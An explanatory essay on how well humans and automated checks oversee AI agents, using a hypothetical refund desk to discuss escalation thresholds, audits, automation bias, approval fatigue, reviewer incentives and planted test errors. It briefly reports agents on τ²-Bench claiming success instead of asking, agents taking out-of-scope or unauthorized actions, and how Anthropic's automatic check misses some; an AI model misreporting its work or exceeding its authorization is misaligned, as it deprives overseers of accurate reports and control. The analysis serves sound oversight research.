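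Turan's study comes closer to testing whether a language model escalates when it should. Fixed rules scored the clear cases among the 125 coding actions, the model gave the rest a risk score, and the system escalated any action above a threshold. With Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, a threshold low enough to escalate every dangerous action also escalated almost every safe one. With Sonnet, a stronger model, the system could let a few actions through without missing a dangerous one.

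Turan's summary figure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is roughly the average share of dangerous actions among those that the system lets through. Haiku's was 0.37. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, so a system that guessed would score about 0.66 and even a perfect one about 0.30. Haiku therefore ranked the actions fairly well overall. It failed at the safest end of the scale, where a system decides without a person, because at least one dangerous action scored as low as the harmless ones.

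Turan chose hard actions and counted letting through the worst kind as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which favors escalating almost everything. It also isn't obvious which actions were risky. Three simulated reviewers, language models with different instructions, agreed only moderately. One rated 87 of the actions safe and another only 45.

Data from real use are more encouraging but less direct. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, which suggests that its questions track difficulty to some extent. The finding doesn't show whether Claude Code asked in the cases that later went wrong. In such cases, the agents on *τ²-Bench* often reported success instead of asking.

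### Errors that look safe

Chow's proof assumes that the system has the exact probability of each answer. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, examined what happens when the probabilities are only estimates. The system accepts cases it should have rejected when it overestimates its chance of being right, and rejects cases it could have settled when it underestimates that chance. The paper shows that no single threshold corrects both mistakes.

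For example, suppose the agent estimates a 1% chance of error for each warranty claim in the table, but the real figure is 10%. All 1,000 claims fall below the 4% threshold, so none go to a person and the desk delivers 100 silent errors a day. Lowering the threshold to 2% would send more of the other cases to people, but none of these claims.

An audit would find the problem because it would select cases without using the agent's confidence. If the shop checks a random 200 of its 9,500 finished cases each day, about 21 will be warranty claims, and about two of those will be wrong. After two weeks the auditors will have seen nearly 300 claims and about 30 errors, enough to show that the agent's estimate of 1% is far too low.

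The shop can then set a separate threshold for each category, as Fumera and colleagues recommend. In their experiment, software identified crops in images of farmland, and separate thresholds gave more accurate results than a single one at the same rejection rate. They set the thresholds on the same data they used for testing, so the gain was probably smaller than it looked, but the principle is sound.

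If agents get 10% of warranty claims wrong, Chow's rule sends all 1,000 of the day's claims to a person. The reviews would cost $4,000 a day and the reviewers' own mistakes another $4,000, compared with $20,000 for the agents' errors. But the reviews would also add 100 hours of work a day, tripling the desk's load from 50 hours to 150. A separate threshold for warranty claims can select the whole category but not the 100 wrong answers in it. If the audit shows what the agents are getting wrong, correcting their instructions would be much cheaper than reviewing every claim.

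A system that learns from its reviewers still needs audits. Saketos and colleagues point out that when a system accepts an AI answer, it gets no feedback on whether the answer was right. If the first few cases of some kind happen to go well, the system may stop escalating that kind and never receive the evidence that would correct it. On the medical questions with the larger model, a version that relied on the average so far had about 22 times the extra cost of their method. Their method avoids this problem by assuming that the AI is unreliable on a kind of case until the expert has checked enough of them.

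That works in their simulation because the AI's accuracy never changes. At a real desk, a new model or a new type of fraud could make a safe kind of case dangerous after the system had stopped escalating it. Wang and Rachev's rule for falling reliability has a related gap, because it assumes the system has already detected the decline. Random audits can detect both problems, but only after some errors have reached customers.

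The shop can also direct its audits to where they will be most informative. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) divides a fixed budget of human checks among tasks when nobody knows in advance how reliable the AI is at each. It starts from a sampling rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. For equally important tasks that cost the same to check, the number of checks on each should be proportional to the standard deviation of what the AI's answer leaves unexplained. If the shop has two equally large categories with error rates of 1% and 10%, the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.3, so 50 of the 200 daily checks should go to the first and 150 to the second.

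Ye and colleagues' method learns these differences as it collects human answers. On artificial data, it matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the saving was at most 4.5%, and the respondents were giving their own opinions, not reviewing an AI's decisions. The method estimates averages and doesn't choose which individual cases a person should see, so it suits audits better than escalation. It also gives extra checks to tasks with few results so far, which helps in a shop whose warranty claims looked safe until somebody checked them.

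## Whether human reviewers catch the errors put before them

Whether the refund desk should escalate a case depends partly on how often the reviewer gets such cases wrong, and her error rate depends on the task she is given.

When an agent escalates the parcel that contained somebody else's order, the reviewer has to work out what happened. She needs to know the business and find facts that the agent couldn't, perhaps by phoning the warehouse. To approve a proposed action, she has to predict what it will do and compare that with what somebody asked for, often within seconds and in the middle of other work. To find a silent error in finished work, she has to doubt a result that looks right, guess what might be wrong and look for a fact that would reveal the mistake.

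| Job | What it mainly needs | Share of cases the agent would get wrong at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding an escalated case | Knowledge of the business and access to missing facts | 30% (150 of 500) |
| Approving every decision | Foresight and steady attention | 3.4% (340 of 10,000) |
| Auditing finished cases | Suspicion and a check that could expose the error | 2% (190 of 9,500) |

How well people catch errors in one review job is weak evidence of how well they catch them in another. A supervisor who is excellent at resolving warehouse disputes may still approve her hundredth routine payment without checking it properly, and a careful approver may not know which record would expose a wrong refund. The desk's invented error rates also differ between jobs by a factor of 15, and people are worse at finding errors when errors are rare. Experiments on people who oversee AI agents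 have mostly tested approvals and reviews of finished work, so the evidence on escalated cases is largely indirect.

### Errors that hardly ever appear

Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. A person watching a live stream of refunds is in a similar position, but an auditor can set her own pace, so the rarity of errors probably matters more to her than the length of her shift.

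Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of this effect disappeared if people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found frequent misses with more realistic luggage images, even when people could correct themselves.

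The effect also appears among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases they saw showed cancer, they missed 12%.

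If the refund desk's auditor also misses 30% of errors, she will find about three of the four errors in her daily sample of 200, and the shop will estimate its error rate at 1.4% when it is really 2%. The shop can correct for this by adding cases with known errors to her sample, much as airports show luggage screeners artificial images of weapons.

Escalation reduces the problem because errors are more common among the escalated cases. A reviewer who finds something wrong in three cases out of ten has good reason to keep looking. But three in ten is an average over all the desk's exceptions. If the agent escalates some refunds only because they exceed the $500 limit, and its proposed answers for those are nearly always right, then reviewing them is also a search for rare errors.

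### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer that prompted them when a gauge needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, students who had it responded to 59% of events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended a wrong action, most followed it even though the gauges contradicted it.

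Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but experts still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of images when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

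*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. This is encouraging for knowledge exceptions, if the desk escalates the cases that its staff handle better than its agents do, but discouraging for human approval of the routine cases that agents already handle well.

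### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article put the rate at 93%. Neither rate proves that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic's planted test is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

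Approval fatigue, the usual explanation for such results, accounts for only part of this one, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The later decline may also reflect which testers remained, since people who reach 50 prompts quickly may be the ones who click fastest. Testers had less reason to care than real users, because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automatic check. Even so, the true rate would have to be far higher than 13.6% for human review to be a dependable safeguard.

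Reviewers miss errors partly because approval prompts give them very little to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes anything the script contains. Of the 290 reports of trouble that the paper analyzes, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

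People often respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, concludes that people can approve repeatedly because they are rushed or tired, so a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. At the refund desk, forty approvals in a row may mean that the limit is too low or that the reviewer has stopped reading.

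Reviewers may catch more errors when prompts are written in plainer language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was traveling. Participants who were asked to approve each action, described in ordinary language, blocked 60% of these seven. The result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, since out-of-scope actions were common and participants may have welcomed some of them. For example, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 35% let the assistant read their bank transactions.

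### Checks that pass

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

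In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 usable attempts, although they did some extra checking in 65. Here is where the other 43 attempts failed:

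| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| No check exposed the defect | 34 |
| A check exposed it, but the participant didn't recognize it | 5 |
| The participant recognized it but didn't fix it | 4 |

Participants produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect in about half of all attempts. Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants "never produced the one piece of evidence" needed, but this is true only of most failures, not all. Most failures came from checking the wrong thing, so telling people what could be wrong would probably help more than telling them to check more.

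In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking auditors how sure they are would reveal very little. Time spent was more informative. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though finding and fixing a defect also takes time.

Skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but frequent users of agent tools did no better than other participants. Success also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Most of the agent's answers were wrong, a far higher share than an auditor would usually see, which probably made participants more alert than they would be at work. But they also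 had less at stake than an employee would.

After a visible failure, participants fixed half the hidden defects in the next task, but only one of eleven when a correct answer came between the failure and the defective task. Only six people saw the second sequence, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

Reviewers can also miss errors made by agents that search the web. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once with Magentic-UI, a research system that controls a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them found the right answer.

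Mitchell and colleagues argue from such problems that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs and need to be involved while the agent works. Their argument is weaker at the refund desk, where the auditor can also check the payment records, though the auditor can't tell from those records that the agent misread a photograph.

### Arriving after the agent has done the work

An exception handler usually first sees a case after something has gone wrong with it. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people made navigation decisions with a computer's help until that help became unavailable. Those who had relied on full automation then understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had seen the same information but had not had to make sense of it. The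 loss was smaller when people had kept part of the decision.

In the Magentic-UI sessions, people wanted to leave the agent running and return later. When they returned, they found its long record of steps tiring to read, and one said it was hard to go back if he didn't check immediately. The record also left out information they needed, such as the sources the agent never tried and the choices it made without mentioning them. For example, the agent had assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two people noticed.

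At the refund desk, a good handover for the mixed-up parcel would therefore list the records the agent could not find and any assumption that would change the refund if it were wrong. "I relied on the 9:14 scan because the later one has no parcel number" is much more useful than "The warehouse record shows the right parcel", which leaves the reviewer to repeat the search or accept the agent's conclusion.

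More context can also do harm, because the agent's account may lead the reviewer to the agent's conclusion. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in Anthropic's automatic check for auto mode, an AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The check doesn't see the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When the developers added the explanations and the results of earlier steps, the check caught fewer unauthorized actions. Human reviewers may respond differently, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that they can also be persuaded. A handover should probably present the photograph and the records before the agent's recommendation.

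### What designers have tried

Better displays have mostly made reviewers faster. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of finished web searches. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. However, the tasks differed between the displays, and the checklist took longest to use. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

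The third study compared the standard interface with a new one that included the checklist. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the standard one. The averages in the paper imply that the 12 participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, so the gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms. With the new interface, they took about 230 seconds to catch an error, down from 271, but their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The green check marks beside the requirements may have reassured them, though the marks repeated the agent's own claims about which requirements it had met.

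Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer targets automation bias more directly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think first. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong AI advice compared with showing an explanation, though people liked the most effective designs least. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback when they tested 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

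Forming her own opinion first also takes the reviewer longer. If it adds two minutes to each of the desk's 500 daily exceptions, the desk needs almost 17 more hours of work a day, or about three more people. The shop could reserve the practice for the audit sample and for disputes where the reviewer knows more than the agent.

Yan's experiment suggests that sending fewer requests may not be enough to cure approval fatigue. One group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11, yet they blocked only 40% of the out-of-scope actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully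 randomized. But most of the out-of-scope actions that went ahead did so because people approved them, and only 15 of the 148 went ahead automatically.

Reviewers may catch more errors if they get fewer requests, each covering a meaningful piece of work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans probably reflect changes of mind rather than caught errors, but a developer can compare a plan with what she wanted, which is hard to do with one command out of a hundred.

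The timing of a request matters too. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, point out that an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time. They had 48 people supervise tasks of 8 to 16 steps, either checking only at the end or also at points that a model chose to minimize total time. The extra checks shortened the whole task by 13.5%, and each check took 38% less time because people only had to consider the latest steps. If the error came early, the saving was about 29%, but if it came late, the checks took slightly more time than they saved. The experiment measured speed, so it doesn't show that people caught more errors. It does suggest that a handover takes less time when the person joins before there is a long history to reconstruct.

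Another option is to have software check the agents' actions. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people blocked 13.6%. On 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, an earlier version let 17% through, and Anthropic warned against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems. In most of the misses the developers examined, the check had correctly classed the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorized by the user. The user is well placed to correct that error because she knows what she meant, but only if she reads the prompt. In Yan's study, an AI model filtered out routine actions for one group, leaving only ten prompts, seven of them out of scope. The group still approved 46% of those seven.

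## Why paying people to check gets harder as AI errors become rare

A reviewer who can find errors still needs a reason to look for them. Her employer can pay her to look, but this costs more as the agents improve, because a reviewer who accepts everything without checking is right more often. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

### A bonus for being right

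Suppose the refund desk pays a reviewer a bonus *b*, on top of her wage, whenever the final result of a case is right. Looking at a case properly costs her effort worth *c*, and the agent errs with probability *e*. If she looks, she catches any error and gains *b* − *c*. If she doesn't look, she still gets the bonus unless the agent was wrong. Looking pays only if:

*b* − *c* ≥ (1 − *e*) × *b*, so *b* ≥ *c* / *e*

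If a reviewer values the effort of checking a case at $1, the bonus for a right result has to be $100 a case when the agent errs once in 100 cases, and $1,000 when it errs once in 1,000. The employer pays this bonus on every case with a right result. At the first error rate, that includes the 99 in 100 cases where checking changed nothing.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. Their reviewer can choose any level of effort, and more effort gives her a better chance of catching an error. The pay needed to sustain a given level of effort still grows at least in proportion to 1/*e*. For example, if catching every error would take effort worth 50 cents a case to her and catching 80% would take 32 cents' worth, she needs an $80 bonus to catch 80% when the agent errs once in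 100 cases.

The proof assumes that the company can't observe effort, that the reviewer knows the agent's error rate, that she weighs only pay against effort, that every case looks equally risky to her, and that her pay can't fall below zero. The last assumption matters because without it the shop could fine her $100 for each error she let through instead of paying her $100 for each right result. But at one error in 1,000 the fine would have to be $1,000, or 25 hours of wages at the refund desk, and few people would take the job on those terms because even careful reviewers miss some errors.

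The shop could also pay by the batch. Yin and colleagues prove that the cost grows without limit as errors become rare under any rule that depends only on whether results are right, including random rechecks and comparisons with other reviewers. But their lower bound for such rules rises much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*e* if the reviewer doesn't mind risk. Suppose the shop pays a single bonus if all 1,000 cases in a batch are right, and the agent errs once in 1,000. A reviewer who checks nothing has a 37% chance of the bonus, so a bonus of about $1,600 makes $1,000 of effort worthwhile. That comes to $1.60 a case, compared with $1,000 a case when the shop pays for each one separately.

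I think this is the main reason not to take the $1,000 figure literally. Still, if the agent improves to one error in 100,000, the same batch needs a bonus of about $100,000, so the shop would have to use ever larger batches. The shop would also have to find out whether all the results were right, and a reviewer who honestly missed one error would lose the whole bonus.

### What a rational company might do

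Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists three choices a rational company may make even when people and AI together would produce the best results. The company may limit or delay its use of AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

A hypothetical insurance company shows how each choice can make sense. A wrong decision on a claim costs the company $5,000. Having a person decide a claim by hand costs $30, and she makes no mistakes. She has no AI answer to copy, so she needs little incentive to do the work. Checking the agent's decision costs $1 of effort, as before.

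| Agent's error rate | Cost per claim of using the agent alone | Bonus per claim for checking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $10 | Agent with reviewer, $10 |
| 5% | $250 | $20 | Agent with reviewer, $20 |
| 2% | $100 | $50 | Work by hand, $30 |
| 1% | $50 | $100 | Work by hand, $30 |
| 0.1% | $5 | $1,000 | Agent alone, $5 |

At an error rate of 1%, a dollar of effort would prevent $50 of expected losses, but the company would have to pay at least $100 to get it. The company would be better off without the agent, and better off still with one that errs 5% of the time. At 0.1%, it does best to accept the failures. In this example, a more accurate agent leaves the company worse off only at middling error rates, and the harm ends once the agent errs on fewer than 0.6% of claims.

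The idea that a company might prefer weaker AI is older than Bastani and Cachon's paper. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which improving an AI can hurt a firm if people then try less. Athey suggests that a firm may want to leave people in charge of decisions the AI makes better than they do, because being in charge motivates them to pay attention.

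Checking may also stop suddenly. With a $100 bonus, the reviewer in the simple model checks every case when the agent errs 1.1% of the time and none when it errs 0.9% of the time. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar jumps in a model of workers who decide whether to give a task to AI and how carefully to verify the result. A very small difference in workers' ability to detect errors can determine whether they verify at all, and a better AI can lead some of them to delegate too much. The workers in that model are fully rational, so training to correct biases wouldn't help. If real reviewers behave this way, a company could lose most of its checking as soon as it installs a better model.

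The size of the bonus needed depends on the error rate among the cases the reviewer sees, so it helps if she knows where the agent is weak. Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The refund agents in the earlier example got 10% of warranty claims wrong and 2% of all finished cases. A bonus for checking warranty claims has to be $10, or $100 for each error caught. A bonus for checking all finished cases has to be $50, or $2,500 for each error caught.

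This problem affects exception handlers much less than auditors and approvers, because the agents would get about 30% of the escalated cases wrong, and in a real knowledge exception they may have no answer for the person to copy. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) find from experimental data that people put in less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. They conclude that the best policy is to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones, which is similar to exception handling. But a person reviewing a refund that was escalated only because of the $500 limit may have as little reason to check it carefully as an auditor does.

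### Accepting an answer she could improve on

So far the reviewer has only had to check the agent's answer. She may also have to choose between accepting it and working out her own. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person may accept the AI's answer even when she knows that hers would be better. She accepts it if:

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − effort / (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

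Suppose a reviewer would be right 95% of the time if she worked out her own answer, and the agent is right 90% of the time. Working out her own answer costs her $1 of effort, and she personally gains $10 from being right rather than wrong. The effort is worthwhile for her only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points, so she accepts any answer with at least an 85% chance of being right, including the agent's.

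A reviewer's willingness to give up some accuracy to save effort is a problem only because her stake in accuracy is smaller than the company's. Holstein and colleagues regard it as a misalignment that disappears only when reviewing takes no effort, which is too strong because the company also pays for that effort. Their formula has the same form as Chow's rule for deciding when a case is worth a person's time. At the refund desk, an error costs $200 and a review costs $4, so the shop should give up at most two percentage points of accuracy to save a review, but the reviewer gives up five.

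To test a remedy, Holstein and colleagues paid 180 people to identify objects in distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and could accept the suggestion or solve the image themselves. They had five minutes for up to 30 images. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Another earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus 6 pence if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80.

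| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people are better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

People offered a bonus on every image for pressing "solve" mostly pressed it, but then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some of these answers may reflect real agreement, but participants wrote that they chose "solve" for the money on images they would otherwise have left to the AI.

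The targeted bonus worked better, especially on the images where people had something to add, but it also increased mental effort and slowed people down. Multiplying the averages gives about 15 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 with no bonus and 17 with the bonus on every image. A team with a long queue might therefore prefer no bonus. The overall gain of one percentage point is small compared with the differences between participants. People who spend 12 minutes on an online study may also respond to pennies differently from employees.

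### Watching, caring and paying for catches

If the shop could observe effort, it could avoid the paradox by paying for effort directly, at $1 a case. Its software can record whether an auditor opened the payment record, but not whether she read it. The shop can do better by asking her to type in the amount that the bank received, which she can't do without looking. This works for checks that somebody can specify in advance, but deciding whether a photograph shows damage from transit leaves no comparable evidence of effort.

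Many professionals also care about their work without a bonus. According to Wharton's summary, which gives no measurements, professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. In the simple model, whether they can depends on what the reviewer cares about. If letting down a customer would feel as bad to her as losing $50, her concern works like a $50 bonus, which is enough at an error rate of 2% and far too little at 0.1%. If she checks because she thinks checking is her job, the error rate makes no difference.

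Experts don't always defer to AI. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators of hundreds of radiologists. They were given an AI tool that outperformed about three quarters of them on its own, yet their average performance stayed roughly unchanged. This was partly because they gave the tool's predictions too little weight, whereas radiologists trying only to save effort would have given them too much.

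A reviewer's effort also depends on how often she thinks the agent errs. If she believes it errs once in 1,000 cases when it really errs once in 100, a $100 bonus for catching an error seems to her worth only ten cents per case, and she stops looking. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited time among projects. If the workers judge the AI correctly, they rightly spend less effort on each project as the AI improves, and total output rises because they complete more projects. If they overrate the AI, they cut their effort too much, and a better AI can reduce total output. Telling reviewers what the audits found would correct such mistakes, but reviewers who had overestimated the error rate could then check less carefully.

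The shop could instead pay the reviewer only for the errors she catches. If the agent errs once in 100 cases, she still needs $100 per catch, but the shop pays that only once in 100 cases, so checking costs $1 a case on average. If the agent errs once in 1,000 cases, the reward rises to $1,000 and the average cost stays at $1. In theory this solves the problem, and Yin and colleagues' proof doesn't rule it out, because the payment depends on whether the agent was wrong and not only on whether the final result is right.

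Paying a reviewer for each error she catches also creates problems. She gains from "correcting" answers that were right, so somebody has to verify each catch. She also has a reason not to report a faulty instruction that causes the same error every day, because she is paid each time she catches it. Her income becomes unpredictable, with one payment of $1,000 every five days on average if she checks 200 cases a day. When she catches nothing for two weeks, her employer can't tell whether she stopped looking or the agent stopped making mistakes. Her employer also can't set the reward correctly without knowing the error rate, which is what it hired her to find out.

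### Errors planted on purpose

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors at a rate the company chooses. They call the planted cases sentinel tasks. The company makes the AI's answer wrong in a small random share of cases, knows the right answer in advance, and pays a bonus when the reviewer corrects it. She can't tell which cases these are, so she has to check them all. If the company plants errors in a share *s* of cases, looking pays when:

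*s* × *b* ≥ *c*, so *b* ≥ *c* / *s*

If the refund desk plants errors in 2% of the 200 cases it audits each day, it needs a bonus of $50 for each planted error caught. It pays at most four bonuses a day, for a total of $200, or $1 a case, however rarely the agent itself makes mistakes. If the desk instead paid a bonus for every right result, it would need a $50 bonus at an agent error rate of 2%, which would cost $10,000 a day. At 0.2% it would need a $500 bonus, which would cost $100,000 a day.

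Ordinary rechecks of the reviewer's work don't have this effect. If a supervisor rechecks a random tenth of her cases, the agent will have been right in nearly all of them, so she can pass without having looked.

Planting errors takes time as well as bonus money. Somebody has to create each error and record the right answer, and the shop learns nothing new about its agents from the time the reviewer spends on these cases. Planting errors in 10% of cases would lower the bonus to $10 but take up an hour of her day, at three minutes a case. Planting them in 0.5% would take three minutes but require a $200 bonus. Yin and colleagues report that their method, which also chooses the most informative cases for people to label, cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. They simulated the human effort from their own formula, so these savings assume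 that people behave as the theory predicts.

Whether planted errors would get real reviewers to check answers depends largely on the quality of those errors. A company can alter correct answers, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes that look unnatural. Or it can reuse real mistakes that people corrected earlier, which look natural but are limited in number. Yin and colleagues argue that a reviewer generally can't recognize a planted error without checking the answer. But a reviewer at a refund desk might recognize one if the order is a year old or she remembers the customer. She could then check only the suspicious cases, and she would have no incentive to find real errors.

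Planting errors also teaches reviewers what to look for. If the shop plants only wrong amounts, an auditor will learn to compare amounts and may stop looking at photographs. The shop can vary the errors, but it can plant only the kinds it already knows about. When the reviewer approves actions before they happen, the software must also block any planted action she approves.

Airport luggage screening is an older example of the use of planted errors. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses a system called Threat Image Projection to add artificial threat images to X-rays of real passengers' bags. The TSA's *Covert Testing* explains that when officers begin to discover its covert testing methods consistently, the testers start again with harder ones. Keeping records also takes work. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that incompatible software and a lack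 of automatic uploading had kept airports from sending the complete results that TSA policy required to the agency's national database.

The airport system is a precedent for planting errors, though not necessarily for paying a bonus for finding them. A later version of *Covert Testing* describes the purpose as finding weaknesses in training, procedures and technology, not catching officers who miss an object. A refund desk could similarly use planted errors to learn which kinds its auditors miss. It would need new ones whenever it changed models, because a new model is likely to make different mistakes.

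## Why firms cut back human review

Even if every reviewer checked cases as carefully as her employer wanted, the employer could still decide to have fewer cases checked. A review costs money every time but prevents a loss only when the agent was wrong and the reviewer notices. Part of that loss may also have fallen on somebody else. A company that considers only its own money will review a case if:

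chance of error × loss × share of errors caught × company's share of the loss > cost of the review

Suppose a bank's AI agent makes a mistake in 0.5% of cases, each mistake causes a $1,000 loss, and reviewers catch 80% of mistakes at $3 a review. A review then prevents an average of $4 in losses across everyone affected (0.005 × $1,000 × 0.8), which is more than it costs. But if customers bear half of the loss, a review saves the bank only $2, so the bank skips it. The bank would review only if it bore more than 75% of the loss.

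Cutting back review is sometimes justified. Once the agent's error rate falls below 0.375%, a review prevents less than $3 in losses, and even the customers would be paying for more checking than it is worth. But this bank stops reviewing at 0.75%. Between those two rates, it saves money by skipping reviews that would have a net benefit for everyone combined.

The company's share of the loss also depends on the kind of error. If an agent refunds a customer too much, the shop bears the whole loss. If it wrongly refuses a refund, the shop keeps the customer's money and loses only if she complains or stops buying. A shop that followed the formula strictly would check generous refunds closely and refusals hardly at all.

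### What remains when agents get cheap

As agents get cheaper, the people who check them account for a larger share of the cost. According to *Where AI agents pay off*, by the consultancy McKinsey, human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable cost of running an agent on a customer-service task in banking, at July 2026 prices. Tokens, the units of text that AI suppliers charge for, make up 20–25%.

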